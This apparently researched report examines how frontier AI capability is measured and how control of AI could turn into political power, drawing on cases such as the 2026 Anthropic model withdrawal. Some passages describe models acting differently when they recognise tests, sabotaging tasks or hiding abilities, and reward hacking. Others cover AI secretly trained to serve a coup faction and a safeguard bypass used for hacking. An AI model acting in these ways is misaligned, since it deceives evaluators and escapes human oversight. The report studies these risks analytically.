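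In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's normally secret loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) and proposed using loss to slow AI development. Developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and none would cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a specified milestone. Loss is useful for this purpose because it summarizes broad ability in one number, does not hit a ceiling as ordinary tests do, and can be measured before reinforcement learning begins.

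Such a limit might apply very soon. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, and OpenAI's best unreleased model in November was at 0.732. The company would reach 0.70 in about eleven weeks at the recent rate, or in about a year and a half at the earlier one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the acceleration is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test text was small.

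Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied by publishing Anthropic's loss figures and three objections to a limit based on loss. The first is that loss ignores everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number:

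| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound.

He also argues that developers could distort the measure cheaply. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the fullest account of his article, by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, lists several ways to make loss look worse without harming the finished model, such as changing the size of the last training steps. This would cost a company nothing because customers do not pay for low loss, but the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results to look worse on a capability index.

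His remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, the smallest had the worst score for misaligned behavior, 3.19, and the largest had the best, 2.67. This is weak evidence that larger models behave better, as Kaplan partly concedes, because the largest model was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested.

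Comparing losses between companies is harder still. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, with a total loss of 1.2 per word. If one uses one token per word and the other uses 1.5, their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8. Dividing total loss by the number of characters would fix this, but the companies would also have to test on the same text. At present each uses its own, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared.

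Kaplan's first objection is enough to rule out a limit based on loss alone. But Pachocki also proposed "other measurements", and Kaplan wants to keep loss as an early warning, so they disagree less than their articles make it seem. Kaplan would prefer to add a capability index, but outsiders could not calculate Anthropic's version. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, it relies on hundreds of tests, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones.

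The same charts showed how much outsiders miss when they rank only released models. Anthropic's best public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4 on the index, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. But Anthropic was already using an unreleased model internally that scored 186.3. The 6.9-point gap between Anthropic's two models was more than twice the 3-point gap between the two public models. OpenAI also had a stronger unreleased model, but Anthropic had no score for it, so even Anthropic could not tell from these figures which company was ahead.

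### What happens when researchers test models directly

A test with a fixed set of questions eventually becomes too easy. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent, GPT-4 scored 86.4 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2, according to Understanding AI. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent. Two models that score near that maximum may differ greatly in ability. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains that companies justify releasing a model partly by pointing to an upper limit on the risk it poses, and that a test every new model passes can't provide one.

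METR tries to avoid the ceiling by measuring how long a task a model can complete. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, have the model attempt the same tasks, and estimate the model's *50 percent time horizon*, which is the human completion time at which it succeeds half the time. By early 2026 METR was running short of hard tasks. Its suite had few very long ones, and it had guessed the human time for many of those. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

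*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models did worse where the work called for judgment. In one task, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

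The new tasks also show why measurement is getting harder. A program can check in seconds whether code runs, but an expert has to evaluate a proposed research design, and experts may disagree. Reinforcement learning works best on problems that software can check, so models improve fastest on the work that is easiest to test. A researcher who relies on automatic tests could therefore overestimate a model's general ability, even though other problems with testing lead to underestimates.

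Statisticians have also questioned the unit of measurement. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But if the human completion times were off by as much as individual people differ, the horizons themselves would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Because this error would shift all the models the same way, it would matter little for ranking developers but a lot for judging whether any model could do a particular job.

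Some models behave differently when they recognize a test. Suppose a model sabotages none of the tasks it recognizes as tests and 4 percent of the rest. If it recognizes three-quarters of tests, researchers will observe sabotage in 1 percent of them. If its successor recognizes nine-tenths, they will observe 0.4 percent and may conclude that the new model is safer, though it behaves the same in real use. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase as loss falls. The same problem could affect tests of ability if a model had a reason to hide what it can do.

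### How much computing a test allows

A model's score also depends on how long it may work. Each token a model writes while reasoning, running code or correcting mistakes uses computing power, so testers usually stop it after a fixed number of tokens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, varied this limit in *More compute, more capability* and concluded that capability is better described by a curve than by a single score.

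AISI's clearest example is "The Last Ones", a simulated computer network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into completely. None of the models AISI tested could do this with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have reported that no model could do it. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, the successful attempt would have cost at least about $150, which would not deter a criminal gang.

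Low token limits distort results most for the hardest tasks, because the number of tokens a model needs rises with the time a person would need. AISI estimates that a task that takes a person a minute requires thousands of tokens, an hour-long task requires millions, and a week-long task requires billions. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. This horizon is based on an 80 percent success rate, which is stricter than the 50 percent METR uses.

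The token limit also affects how fast AI seems to be improving, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. With the larger budget, the trend over the past year was about 60 percent steeper. If horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the low limit, as AISI had estimated earlier, they would double about every 2.9 months on the steeper trend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesizes that differences in how well models use extra tokens might also explain why OpenAI's loss accelerated in 2026 while capability indices did not.

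Using more tokens does not improve results on every task. On a test of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget, probably because it had no way to check its answers. Where more tokens do help, capability depends partly on how much the user can spend. An intelligence agency that can afford 50 million tokens per attempt gets more hacking capability from the same model than a small firm that can afford 2.5 million.

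### The cryptography disclosure

Outsiders cannot test a model's capabilities if they do not know the model exists. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers made the discoveries separately, "in recent months", while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates.

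Three days earlier, US agencies had issued two notices about the discoveries. One from three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, while the other, from the National Security Agency alone, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Investors could not tell whether the flaws affected Bitcoin, whose security depends on one widely used kind of cryptography. Its price rose briefly after the companies' statement and then fell back.

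No measure in public use would have revealed these findings. Chip counts, released models' scores and published loss curves would have been the same if the researchers had found nothing. The public learned of the weaknesses because two companies and a government chose to disclose them, and others might not. The companies note that American labs are not the only ones doing such research. A foreign agency that made the same discovery would have had a strong reason to keep it secret, so that it could read other countries' messages. The lack of an announcement is therefore not evidence that nobody else knows.

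### When a capability gives its owner power

Uncertainty about what a model can do matters for power only if somebody would use it and nobody could stop them. The chance that a capability changes what someone else does is at most:

P(the model can do it) × P(the owner uses it) × P(nobody blocks it)

Suppose observers put the chance that a new model can break into a ministry's network anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, and the ministry would block half of the attacks that could otherwise succeed. If the model's developer would attempt such an attack with a probability of 0.01, the probability of a successful break-in is between 0.001 and 0.004, and better tests of the model would hardly change anyone's view of the developer's power. If a hostile intelligence agency has stolen the model and would attack with a probability of 0.5, the probability of a successful break-in is between 0.05 and 0.20.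 The same uncertainty about the model therefore creates fifty times as much uncertainty about the agency's power as about the developer's.

Capabilities often go unused even where nobody has a reason to hold back. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam treats this as evidence that the benchmarks exaggerate ability. Part of the gap may instead come from missing information and unclear instructions, which a company could fix without a better model. Either way, an outsider relying on benchmarks alone would greatly overestimate what these two companies were getting from their models.

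Copying can spread a capability while reducing the advantage of having it. If the ministry runs the same model as its attackers, it can look for the same flaws and repair them first. How much this helps depends on timing, since an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. For the weaknesses in cryptography, the defense is known but slow to adopt. The newer post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the flaws, so knowing the flaws no longer helps an attacker against an organization that has switched. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027, and slower organizations will remain exposed for longer.

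A capability can also change behavior without anyone using it against a target. The US government has urged organizations to move to the new standards sooner because of what the two companies found. A bank that follows this advice does something it would not otherwise have done, even though it cannot tell whether its own encryption was ever one of the weak kinds.

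## How control of technology becomes political power

A company can build the best AI model in the world and still have no influence over a government. People who expect control of AI to bring political power often leave out the steps in between, which makes their claim hard to test. Written out, the argument has five premises:

- Premise 1 (control): An actor controls a technical resource, such as chips, data or a model.
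- Premise 2 (dependence): Others rely on this resource and have no good substitute.
- Premise 3 (withholding): The actor can cut them off or set conditions for access.
- Premise 4 (concession): They would rather give way on a political matter than lose the resource.
- Premise 5 (no stronger actor): Nobody more powerful steps in.

If all five premises are true, the actor has power in Dahl's sense. But even if each has an 80 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is only 33 percent.

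### Testing the premises

Control is the easiest premise to check, at least for chips. It can still differ from ownership. At one Memphis data center, for example, SpaceXAI owns the chips but Anthropic uses them. Anyone who steals a model controls their copy as fully as the developer controls the original.

Dependence is harder to observe, because heavy use of a product does not show that its users would struggle without it. Anthropic tried to insist on safeguards for military uses of its Claude models, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The Defense Department responded by trying to designate the company a "supply chain risk". The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that OpenAI signed a contract for work on classified systems a day after the government moved against Anthropic.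 The military wanted Anthropic's technology but could apparently get something similar elsewhere.

Accidents are one way to measure dependence. Akimitsu cites research by Jean-Noël Barrot and Julien Sauvagnat, who found that natural disasters at suppliers caused large losses for their customers, mainly when the supplier made something specialized. Outages at AI companies could provide similar evidence. If a hospital's staff barely notice an afternoon without their usual AI model, losing it might do them little harm, although a short outage doesn't show much about how they would manage without it for a year.

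A simple formula gives the expected loss from defying a threat to withhold a resource:

expected loss = q × L × T

The expected loss from a threat to withhold a resource is q × L × T, where q is the probability that the actor carries out the threat, L is the loss per month without the resource, and T is the number of months it takes to find a substitute. Suppose a frontier developer threatens to withdraw its models from a country's ministries unless parliament drops a licensing bill. The ministries would lose $10 million a month and need six months to switch, and members of parliament think there is a 50 percent chance that the company will carry out the threat. The expected loss is $30 million. If the members value the law at $40 million, they will pass it anyway. If switching took twelve months, the expected loss would be $60 million and they would drop the bill.

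Nobody assigns laws such exact values, but the company could have the same market share in both cases. Carrying out the threat would also cost the company revenue and prompt its other customers to look for a second supplier. Members of parliament who know this will estimate a lower q.

A company's threat to stop supplying government ministries may fail, even if it would work on parliament, because a stronger actor can intervene. A government might order the company to keep supplying them, or take over its data centers in an emergency. Whether it would do so depends on law and political will, which can't be predicted from an inventory of chips.

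### Leverage through supply

Albert Hirschman, co-namesake of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, described this kind of leverage in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). The same trade can matter far more to one partner than to the other. In 1938, Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, but Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 percent of Germany's. Stopping that trade would have caused a crisis in Bulgaria and barely affected Germany. Hirschman called the resulting leverage the *influence effect* of trade.

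He also described a *supply effect*, in which a country uses trade to build up stocks and buy from reliable partners, so that others have less leverage over it. In an article on interest.co.nz, the economist Barry Eichengreen sees the same effect today in countries that stockpile rare earths and try to make their own chips.

Measuring the influence effect requires more than shares of trade. Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) describes a recent economic model that tests Hirschman's predictions, and explains that leverage also depends on how crucial a good is and how easily buyers can replace it. For example, stopping oil exports does far more damage than stopping textile exports of the same value. Hirschman later criticized his own theory in *Beyond asymmetry*, an essay written three decades after the book. He argued that a dependent country has a strong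 motive to escape its dependence, while the dominant country has many other concerns. Leverage may therefore shrink once the dependent country notices it.

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) extended the idea from trade between two countries to global networks. Many networks grow unevenly, so that a few hubs handle most of the traffic. A state with legal authority over a hub, and domestic institutions able to use that authority, can deny its adversaries access (the *chokepoint effect*) or collect information from the traffic (the *panopticon effect*). One of the paper's cases is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments. The United States has used it to trace terrorist financing and has pressed for Iranian banks to be excluded from it.

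A large AI provider could be both a chokepoint and a point of surveillance. If a foreign trade ministry drafts its negotiating position with an American model, the provider can cut off the service and might also be able to read the draft. Ownership and market-share figures describe the chokepoint much better than the surveillance, because a government that reads the traffic has a strong incentive to keep it secret.

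A state may also combine threats. Akimitsu cites a model by Clayton and colleagues (2026), in which a dominant country coordinates threats across many economic relationships. Suppose a smaller country values a disputed policy at $20 billion. Losing access to chips would cost it $12 billion, and losing cloud services would cost another $12 billion. Neither threat alone would make it abandon the policy, but both together would. An analyst who studied the two markets separately would conclude that the country was safe from coercion.

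Before a dispute, outsiders can observe trade flows, market shares and some contracts, but usually not private stockpiles, plans for switching suppliers or threats made in meetings. The cutoffs that occur are also a biased sample of threats, because a threat that works does not have to be carried out.

### Wealth that buys influence

A rich company can pay for political influence without threatening to withhold anything. Akimitsu summarizes a 2017 argument by the economist Luigi Zingales that market power gives a company both the means and the motive to seek political power. Suppose a monopolist earns $10 billion a year more than it would in a competitive market, and a proposed law would halve that excess. The company could spend almost $5 billion a year to stop the law and still come out ahead. A company in a competitive market has no such excess to protect or spend. If the monopolist stops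 the law, it can use the profits it keeps to fund its next campaign.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2008) explain how such influence can survive a change in the rules. They distinguish *de jure* power, which the law assigns, from *de facto* power, which comes from resources or organization. In their model, an elite that loses de jure power can compensate by investing more in de facto power, for example through lobbying, bribery or private force. Its members have more incentive to invest than ordinary citizens do, because each member gains more from a favorable policy.

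This makes it hard to measure political power by spending. In a simplified example with invented units, an elite needs 10 units of influence to keep a policy it likes. Under the old constitution, it has 7 units by law and buys 3. A reform cuts its legal influence to 2, so it buys 8. Its spending has more than doubled, but its power over the policy has not changed. Low spending is also ambiguous, because a company that spends little on politics may be weak or may already have what it wants.

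Campaign reports and lobbying registers show only part of this spending, and informal offers of future jobs leave hardly any record. Companies' wealth is easier to see. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, points out that no company earns as much as 1 percent of world output. This is a fair argument against the idea that one company could already buy whole governments. It is less reassuring about a single law, because a company only has to outspend the other groups that care about that law.

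### Rulers who need fewer people

Workers, soldiers and officials also have power because rulers and employers need their cooperation, which they can withhold by striking, refusing orders or working slowly. AI could weaken this power by giving rulers and employers a substitute for that cooperation.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that control of technology could become political power without a coup or a sudden technical leap. They think states have served their citizens fairly well partly because of elections and partly because states needed citizens to pay taxes, fight and run the administration. If AI companies generated most of the tax revenue and machines did most of the policing, a government would lose less by ignoring the public. Competition would push even reluctant governments to rely less on citizens, since a state that insisted on human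 soldiers or officials might fall behind its rivals.

People could lose influence even as they become richer. Suppose an economy's output grows from $100 to $300 while households' income grows from $60 to $90. Households are 50 percent richer, but their share of income has fallen from 60 to 30 percent, and companies, governments and the AI systems acting for them direct most of the spending. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment* and expect rapid growth to hide it.

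The main historical evidence for this argument is the *rentier state*, which is funded by oil or similar revenue instead of taxes on its people. Such states are often unresponsive to citizens, but the evidence that this revenue is the cause is mixed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remains one. Pensioners are another counterexample, since most neither work nor serve in the army, but politicians still court them because they vote.

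Kulveit and colleagues could reply that Norway's government still needs Norwegian teachers, police and tax officials, and that pensioners' votes count because officials and soldiers will enforce an election result. No country has yet run without that human participation, so there is no direct test of either side's view. Their argument seems plausible for states whose institutions are already weak. For established democracies, the main unknown is whether voting rights can protect people who have lost every other source of leverage.

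AI could also help a small group seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar identify three dangers. Military and government AI systems might be openly loyal to one leader instead of the law. Someone might secretly train AI systems to serve a person or group while the systems appear to behave normally. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI that makes them much better at hacking, weapons design or strategy than anyone else.

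In each case, the plotters need fewer people to agree. Suppose a plot requires the active help of 100 officers, each of whom has a 95 percent chance of agreeing. The chance that all of them agree is about 0.6 percent. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only five officers, the chance rises to 77 percent.

This calculation exaggerates the protection that human soldiers give. Real plots can survive even if some soldiers refuse to take part, and 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes seized a country by persuading other forces not to intervene. But coups are almost unknown in mature democracies, where other forces have usually been willing to defend the constitution. An automated force might stand aside because someone had hacked its software or trained it to do so.

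Some of the change would be visible years in advance. Governments publish how much revenue comes from wages and how many soldiers they employ, and procurement records show some purchases of autonomous weapons. A secret loyalty in an AI system would be far harder to find, because the system would pass ordinary tests. A military could have as many human officers as before and still depend on software that would follow someone else's orders in a crisis.

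### Control over what people learn and believe

An actor that shapes what people want, as Lukes described, may never need to demand a concession. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, a US president proposes to block a merger between two leading AI companies. A council that the companies help to run warns, based on its economic models, that China will overtake the United States. The public asks its AI advisers, most of which run on the two companies' models, and they argue that the merger serves the national interest. The proposal fails. A historian would find advice in the records that everyone seemed to agree with, but no threat or bribe.

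The scenario requires the companies to control most sources of advice and to pursue the same interest. Today's market makes this harder because a voter who distrusts one chatbot can ask another. But asking another offers less protection if the models make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three models has a 10 percent chance of giving misleading advice on a question. If their errors are independent, all three mislead the user 0.1 percent of the time. If one developer has trained its model on the answers of the other two, or all three rely on the same biased sources, the figure could approach 10 percent.

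Kulveit and colleagues also describe how people could lose influence over culture without anyone directing the loss. AI systems could write most of the news and entertainment and choose what each person sees, and people could enjoy the results while having little say over how ideas change. The researchers accept that this outcome is not obviously bad in itself.

Researchers can monitor how many people use each chatbot, and can ask every major model the same political questions each month. A sudden shift in one model's answers would be a useful warning. This method works less well when models adapt to each user, because a researcher's account may get different advice from a voter's. It also measures only what the models write, not whether their advice changes anyone's mind. To measure that, researchers would need a comparable group that did not receive the advice, and such groups will become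 harder to find as more people use AI.

### Why technical leadership may not bring power

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that technological revolutions shift power between states mainly through *general-purpose technologies*, such as electricity or computers, which improve many industries. The gains take decades to arrive and go mostly to the country that spreads the technology widely through its economy, even if another country leads in invention. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States overtook the other industrial powers by using machine tools across many industries. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and some kinds of chips, but American companies adopted computers more widely. Ding attributes much of the difference to education, especially training large numbers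 of ordinary engineers instead of a few brilliant ones.

A new AI system might triple the productivity of every firm that uses it. If 10 percent of firms in the inventing country adopt it, average output rises from 1.0 to 1.2. If a rival country gets the system later but half of its firms adopt it, its average output rises to 2.0. Ranking the countries by their best model would put the inventing country ahead, even though its rival gained more output.

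Ding's history is a strong reason not to equate technical leadership with national power. But his theory concerns economic growth over decades, and leverage in a dispute can depend on what happens in the next month. Wide adoption would make the rival richer but also easier to threaten if its firms rented the system from the inventing country and could not replace it, because losing access would cut the rival's output from 2.0 back to 1.0.

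Open-weight models such as DeepSeek's R1 weaken the threat to withdraw a model. Khawam (2026) emphasizes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A country that runs its hospitals on a downloaded model can keep using it whatever the developer or its government decides. In the formula for expected loss, an open model that is nearly as good as the withdrawn one reduces both L and T.

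How much this protects users depends on what they need the model for. A model six months behind the best is probably good enough for summarizing patient records, but it may be inadequate for defending a network against attackers who have the best one. A developer can also stop publishing new versions, and users still need chips. Khawam thinks export controls can still work against open-weight models at the right chokepoints, but the power would then lie with whoever controls those chokepoints. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent court rulings leave the US government only a narrow path to restricting the models themselves.

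States have legal power that no AI company can match. A government can tax a company, block its exports, exclude it from public contracts and send its executives to prison, and the company has no police force to resist with. On this view, a government would quickly stop a developer that tried to dictate policy. This is a good objection to predictions that companies will replace governments, but a weaker one to worries about concentrated power in general, because a government that can command the leading developers acquires much of what they control.

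### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models before release, and it disclaimed any mandatory licensing. A Just Security analysis argued that the administration could not lawfully have required licenses through the order, because the order relied on no existing law that would allow this. Courts would immediately block any attempt to require them without a plausible legal basis.

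Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export control law to restrict access to two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company received an order on June 12 to block all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Fable 5 had been on general release for three days, while Mythos 5 was available mostly to vetted organizations. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to ensure it complied. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes this as the first known use of US export control powers of this kind.

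The government was apparently concerned about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and had exposed only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. According to the administration's account in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon had raised the problem and Anthropic had failed to take it seriously. Amazon is one of Anthropic's suppliers, and its complaint may have had more effect here than any threat to withhold chips.

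On June 26, the department let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that around 100 organizations were on the list and that they operate or defend critical infrastructure. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

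The withdrawal is unusually clear evidence of the government's power. Anthropic would almost certainly have kept Fable online without the directive, since it had just launched the model and publicly disagreed with the decision. Dahl's M, which here is how much the government raised the probability of withdrawal, was therefore close to 1.

It is harder to say how much the government gained in return for lifting the controls. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look actively for security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. But Anthropic had worked with the government on testing Fable before its launch, and said it supported a legal process for blocking unsafe models. It might have agreed to much of this anyway, so M is probably lower for the commitments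 than for the withdrawal. The government can still pressure Anthropic, because it can reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises.

OpenAI's response suggests that the directive also influenced companies it did not name. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned open access. It got approval for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress treats the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every developer and calls the result a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and says the executive order was never really voluntary. The timing is consistent with the directive influencing OpenAI, but the company was already discussing its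 plans with officials and might have accepted the same request without Anthropic's example.

Officials' motives are the hardest part of the case to observe. A commentary in Transformer suggests that officials were not seriously alarmed by the model and were continuing their feud with Anthropic over military use. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, accepts that the controls may have been legitimate but worries about secrecy. It gives the hypothetical example of a president who gives one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the other. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported in October that the government had still not published its framework. Without it, outsiders can't check whether the government applies the same rules to every company.

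Anthropic depended on the US government for legal permission to operate, which it could not get elsewhere. The government also depended on Anthropic, though much less. Officials restored access to Mythos first for organizations that defend critical infrastructure, which suggests that they did not want them to go without it for long. Foreign users depended on both Anthropic and the US government. Axios reported that losing Mythos had hurt the cyber capabilities of American allies, and Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch".

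The European reaction supports premises 1 to 3, at least for users who needed these models, but not premise 4, because there is no sign that Washington asked European governments for anything in return. The agreement with Anthropic could also create a modest panopticon effect. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and must now report malicious activity to the US government. Foreign governments have reason to ask what counts as malicious, although the reporting requirement does not mean that officials read ordinary conversations.

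A government that uses this power may also weaken it. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that restrictions on American models could help Chinese competitors sell theirs abroad. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) recommend spreading data centers and the chip supply chain across democratic countries so that no single actor controls them. That would help with hardware, but a data center in Paris could not have kept Fable 5 running without Anthropic's cooperation. A European government that wants protection from a loss of access like the one on June 12 needs a model it can run itself.

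### China's critical minerals

China's leverage over critical minerals, including cobalt and gallium, comes much more from refining than from geology. Akimitsu finds that, for every mineral with reported reserves, refining is more concentrated among countries than the reserves are.

China began requiring export licenses for gallium and germanium in August 2023. In December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its controls on chips, China banned exports of both metals and of antimony to the United States. The US Geological Survey had estimated a month earlier that a complete ban on gallium and germanium could reduce American GDP by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01 percent. Although small for the country, the loss would be large for the few companies that need the metals.

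The ban also did not stop all shipments of antimony to the United States. Reuters reported in 2025 that unusually large shipments were arriving through Thailand and Mexico. A country that controls nearly all the refining of a metal can still find it hard to withhold the metal from one buyer if other buyers are willing to resell it.

China's restrictions on rare earths had more effect. In April 2025, China responded to new American tariffs by requiring licenses to export seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Unlike the metals ban, the licenses applied to exports to every country, which made resale harder. Carmakers soon ran short, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week. The United States then restricted sales of chip design software to China. By early July, after talks in London, the United States had lifted its software restrictions and China had agreed to speed up the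 licenses.

The pattern recurred in October 2025, when China announced much broader controls, covering even some foreign-made products with small amounts of Chinese rare earths, and President Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. At the end of the month, China agreed to suspend the new controls for a year. The United States halved one of its tariffs and suspended, also for a year, a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to thousands of subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

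The suspended American rule is the best evidence for premise 4, because export restrictions are part of national security policy and the United States had introduced the rule only a month before. But M is hard to estimate. Both governments were also worried about tariffs, farm exports and financial markets, and the United States might have softened its position for those reasons alone. China also made concessions. American manufacturers depended on Chinese magnets, while Chinese companies depended on American software and customers, so each government could withhold something the other country needed.

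Japan's experience suggests how long such leverage lasts. In 2010, during a dispute over a fishing captain whom Japan had detained, traders reported that China had stopped shipping rare earths to Japan. Researchers still disagree about whether Beijing ordered a halt. Japan released the captain, then spent years building up stocks, financing a mine in Australia and finding ways to use less of the metals. China's share of Japan's rare earth imports fell from about 90 percent to about 60 percent over the next decade. This fits Hirschman's later view that dependent countries work hard to escape, but it also shows that escape may take years, which is too long for a factory with only two months of magnets in its warehouse.

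## Indices proposed for tracking power as AI spreads

The withdrawal of Anthropic's models and China's mineral controls are good evidence about particular disputes, but even many such cases might not show whether technology companies as a group had gained power over the past year. Democracy researchers handle a similar problem with yearly ratings such as V-Dem's, and several groups have proposed measures of this kind for AI. Some are *composite indices*, which combine several weighted indicators into a single score.

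### The AI Power Disparity Index

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) divides the people and organizations that shape AI into four groups: academia, civil society (the public and the organizations that represent it), the technology sector and governments. It treats each group's power over each of the others separately, which gives 12 relations. For each relation, the index would record Dahl's bases, means, scope and degree of power, and the cost to each side.

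The dispute of June 2026 shows what an entry could look like. For the US government's power over Anthropic, the base was export control law, the means was a directive, the scope was the availability of two models, and the degree was close to 1. The government's costs included a temporary loss of access to Mythos for organizations that defend critical infrastructure, and Anthropic's included lost sales.

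That entry covers only one government and one company. An entry for all governments and all technology companies would average very different relations and leave out power within a group, such as a cloud company's power over a developer it supplies. Kim and colleagues accept that the groups are not uniform and suggest that the final index could split the technology sector into ten actors. The index would then have 936 entries, covering 156 relations among 13 actors.

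The index also uses a later definition, from a textbook that Dahl co-wrote, in which A has power over B only if B moves in the direction A wants. This excludes negative power, where A's actions move B the opposite way. For example, if a super PAC's spending turned voters against its own candidate, the index would not record that effect.

Kim and colleagues recommend choosing the indicators with the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own until the answers stabilize. In the first round, the experts would say whether the index is a good idea, and in later rounds they would choose the actors, indicators and data sources. Anonymity matters because some of the experts have power over others, and an academic might hesitate to contradict a company that funds research. But the panel would include people from the groups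 whose power the index would measure, and a company has a reason to favor indicators that make it look weak.

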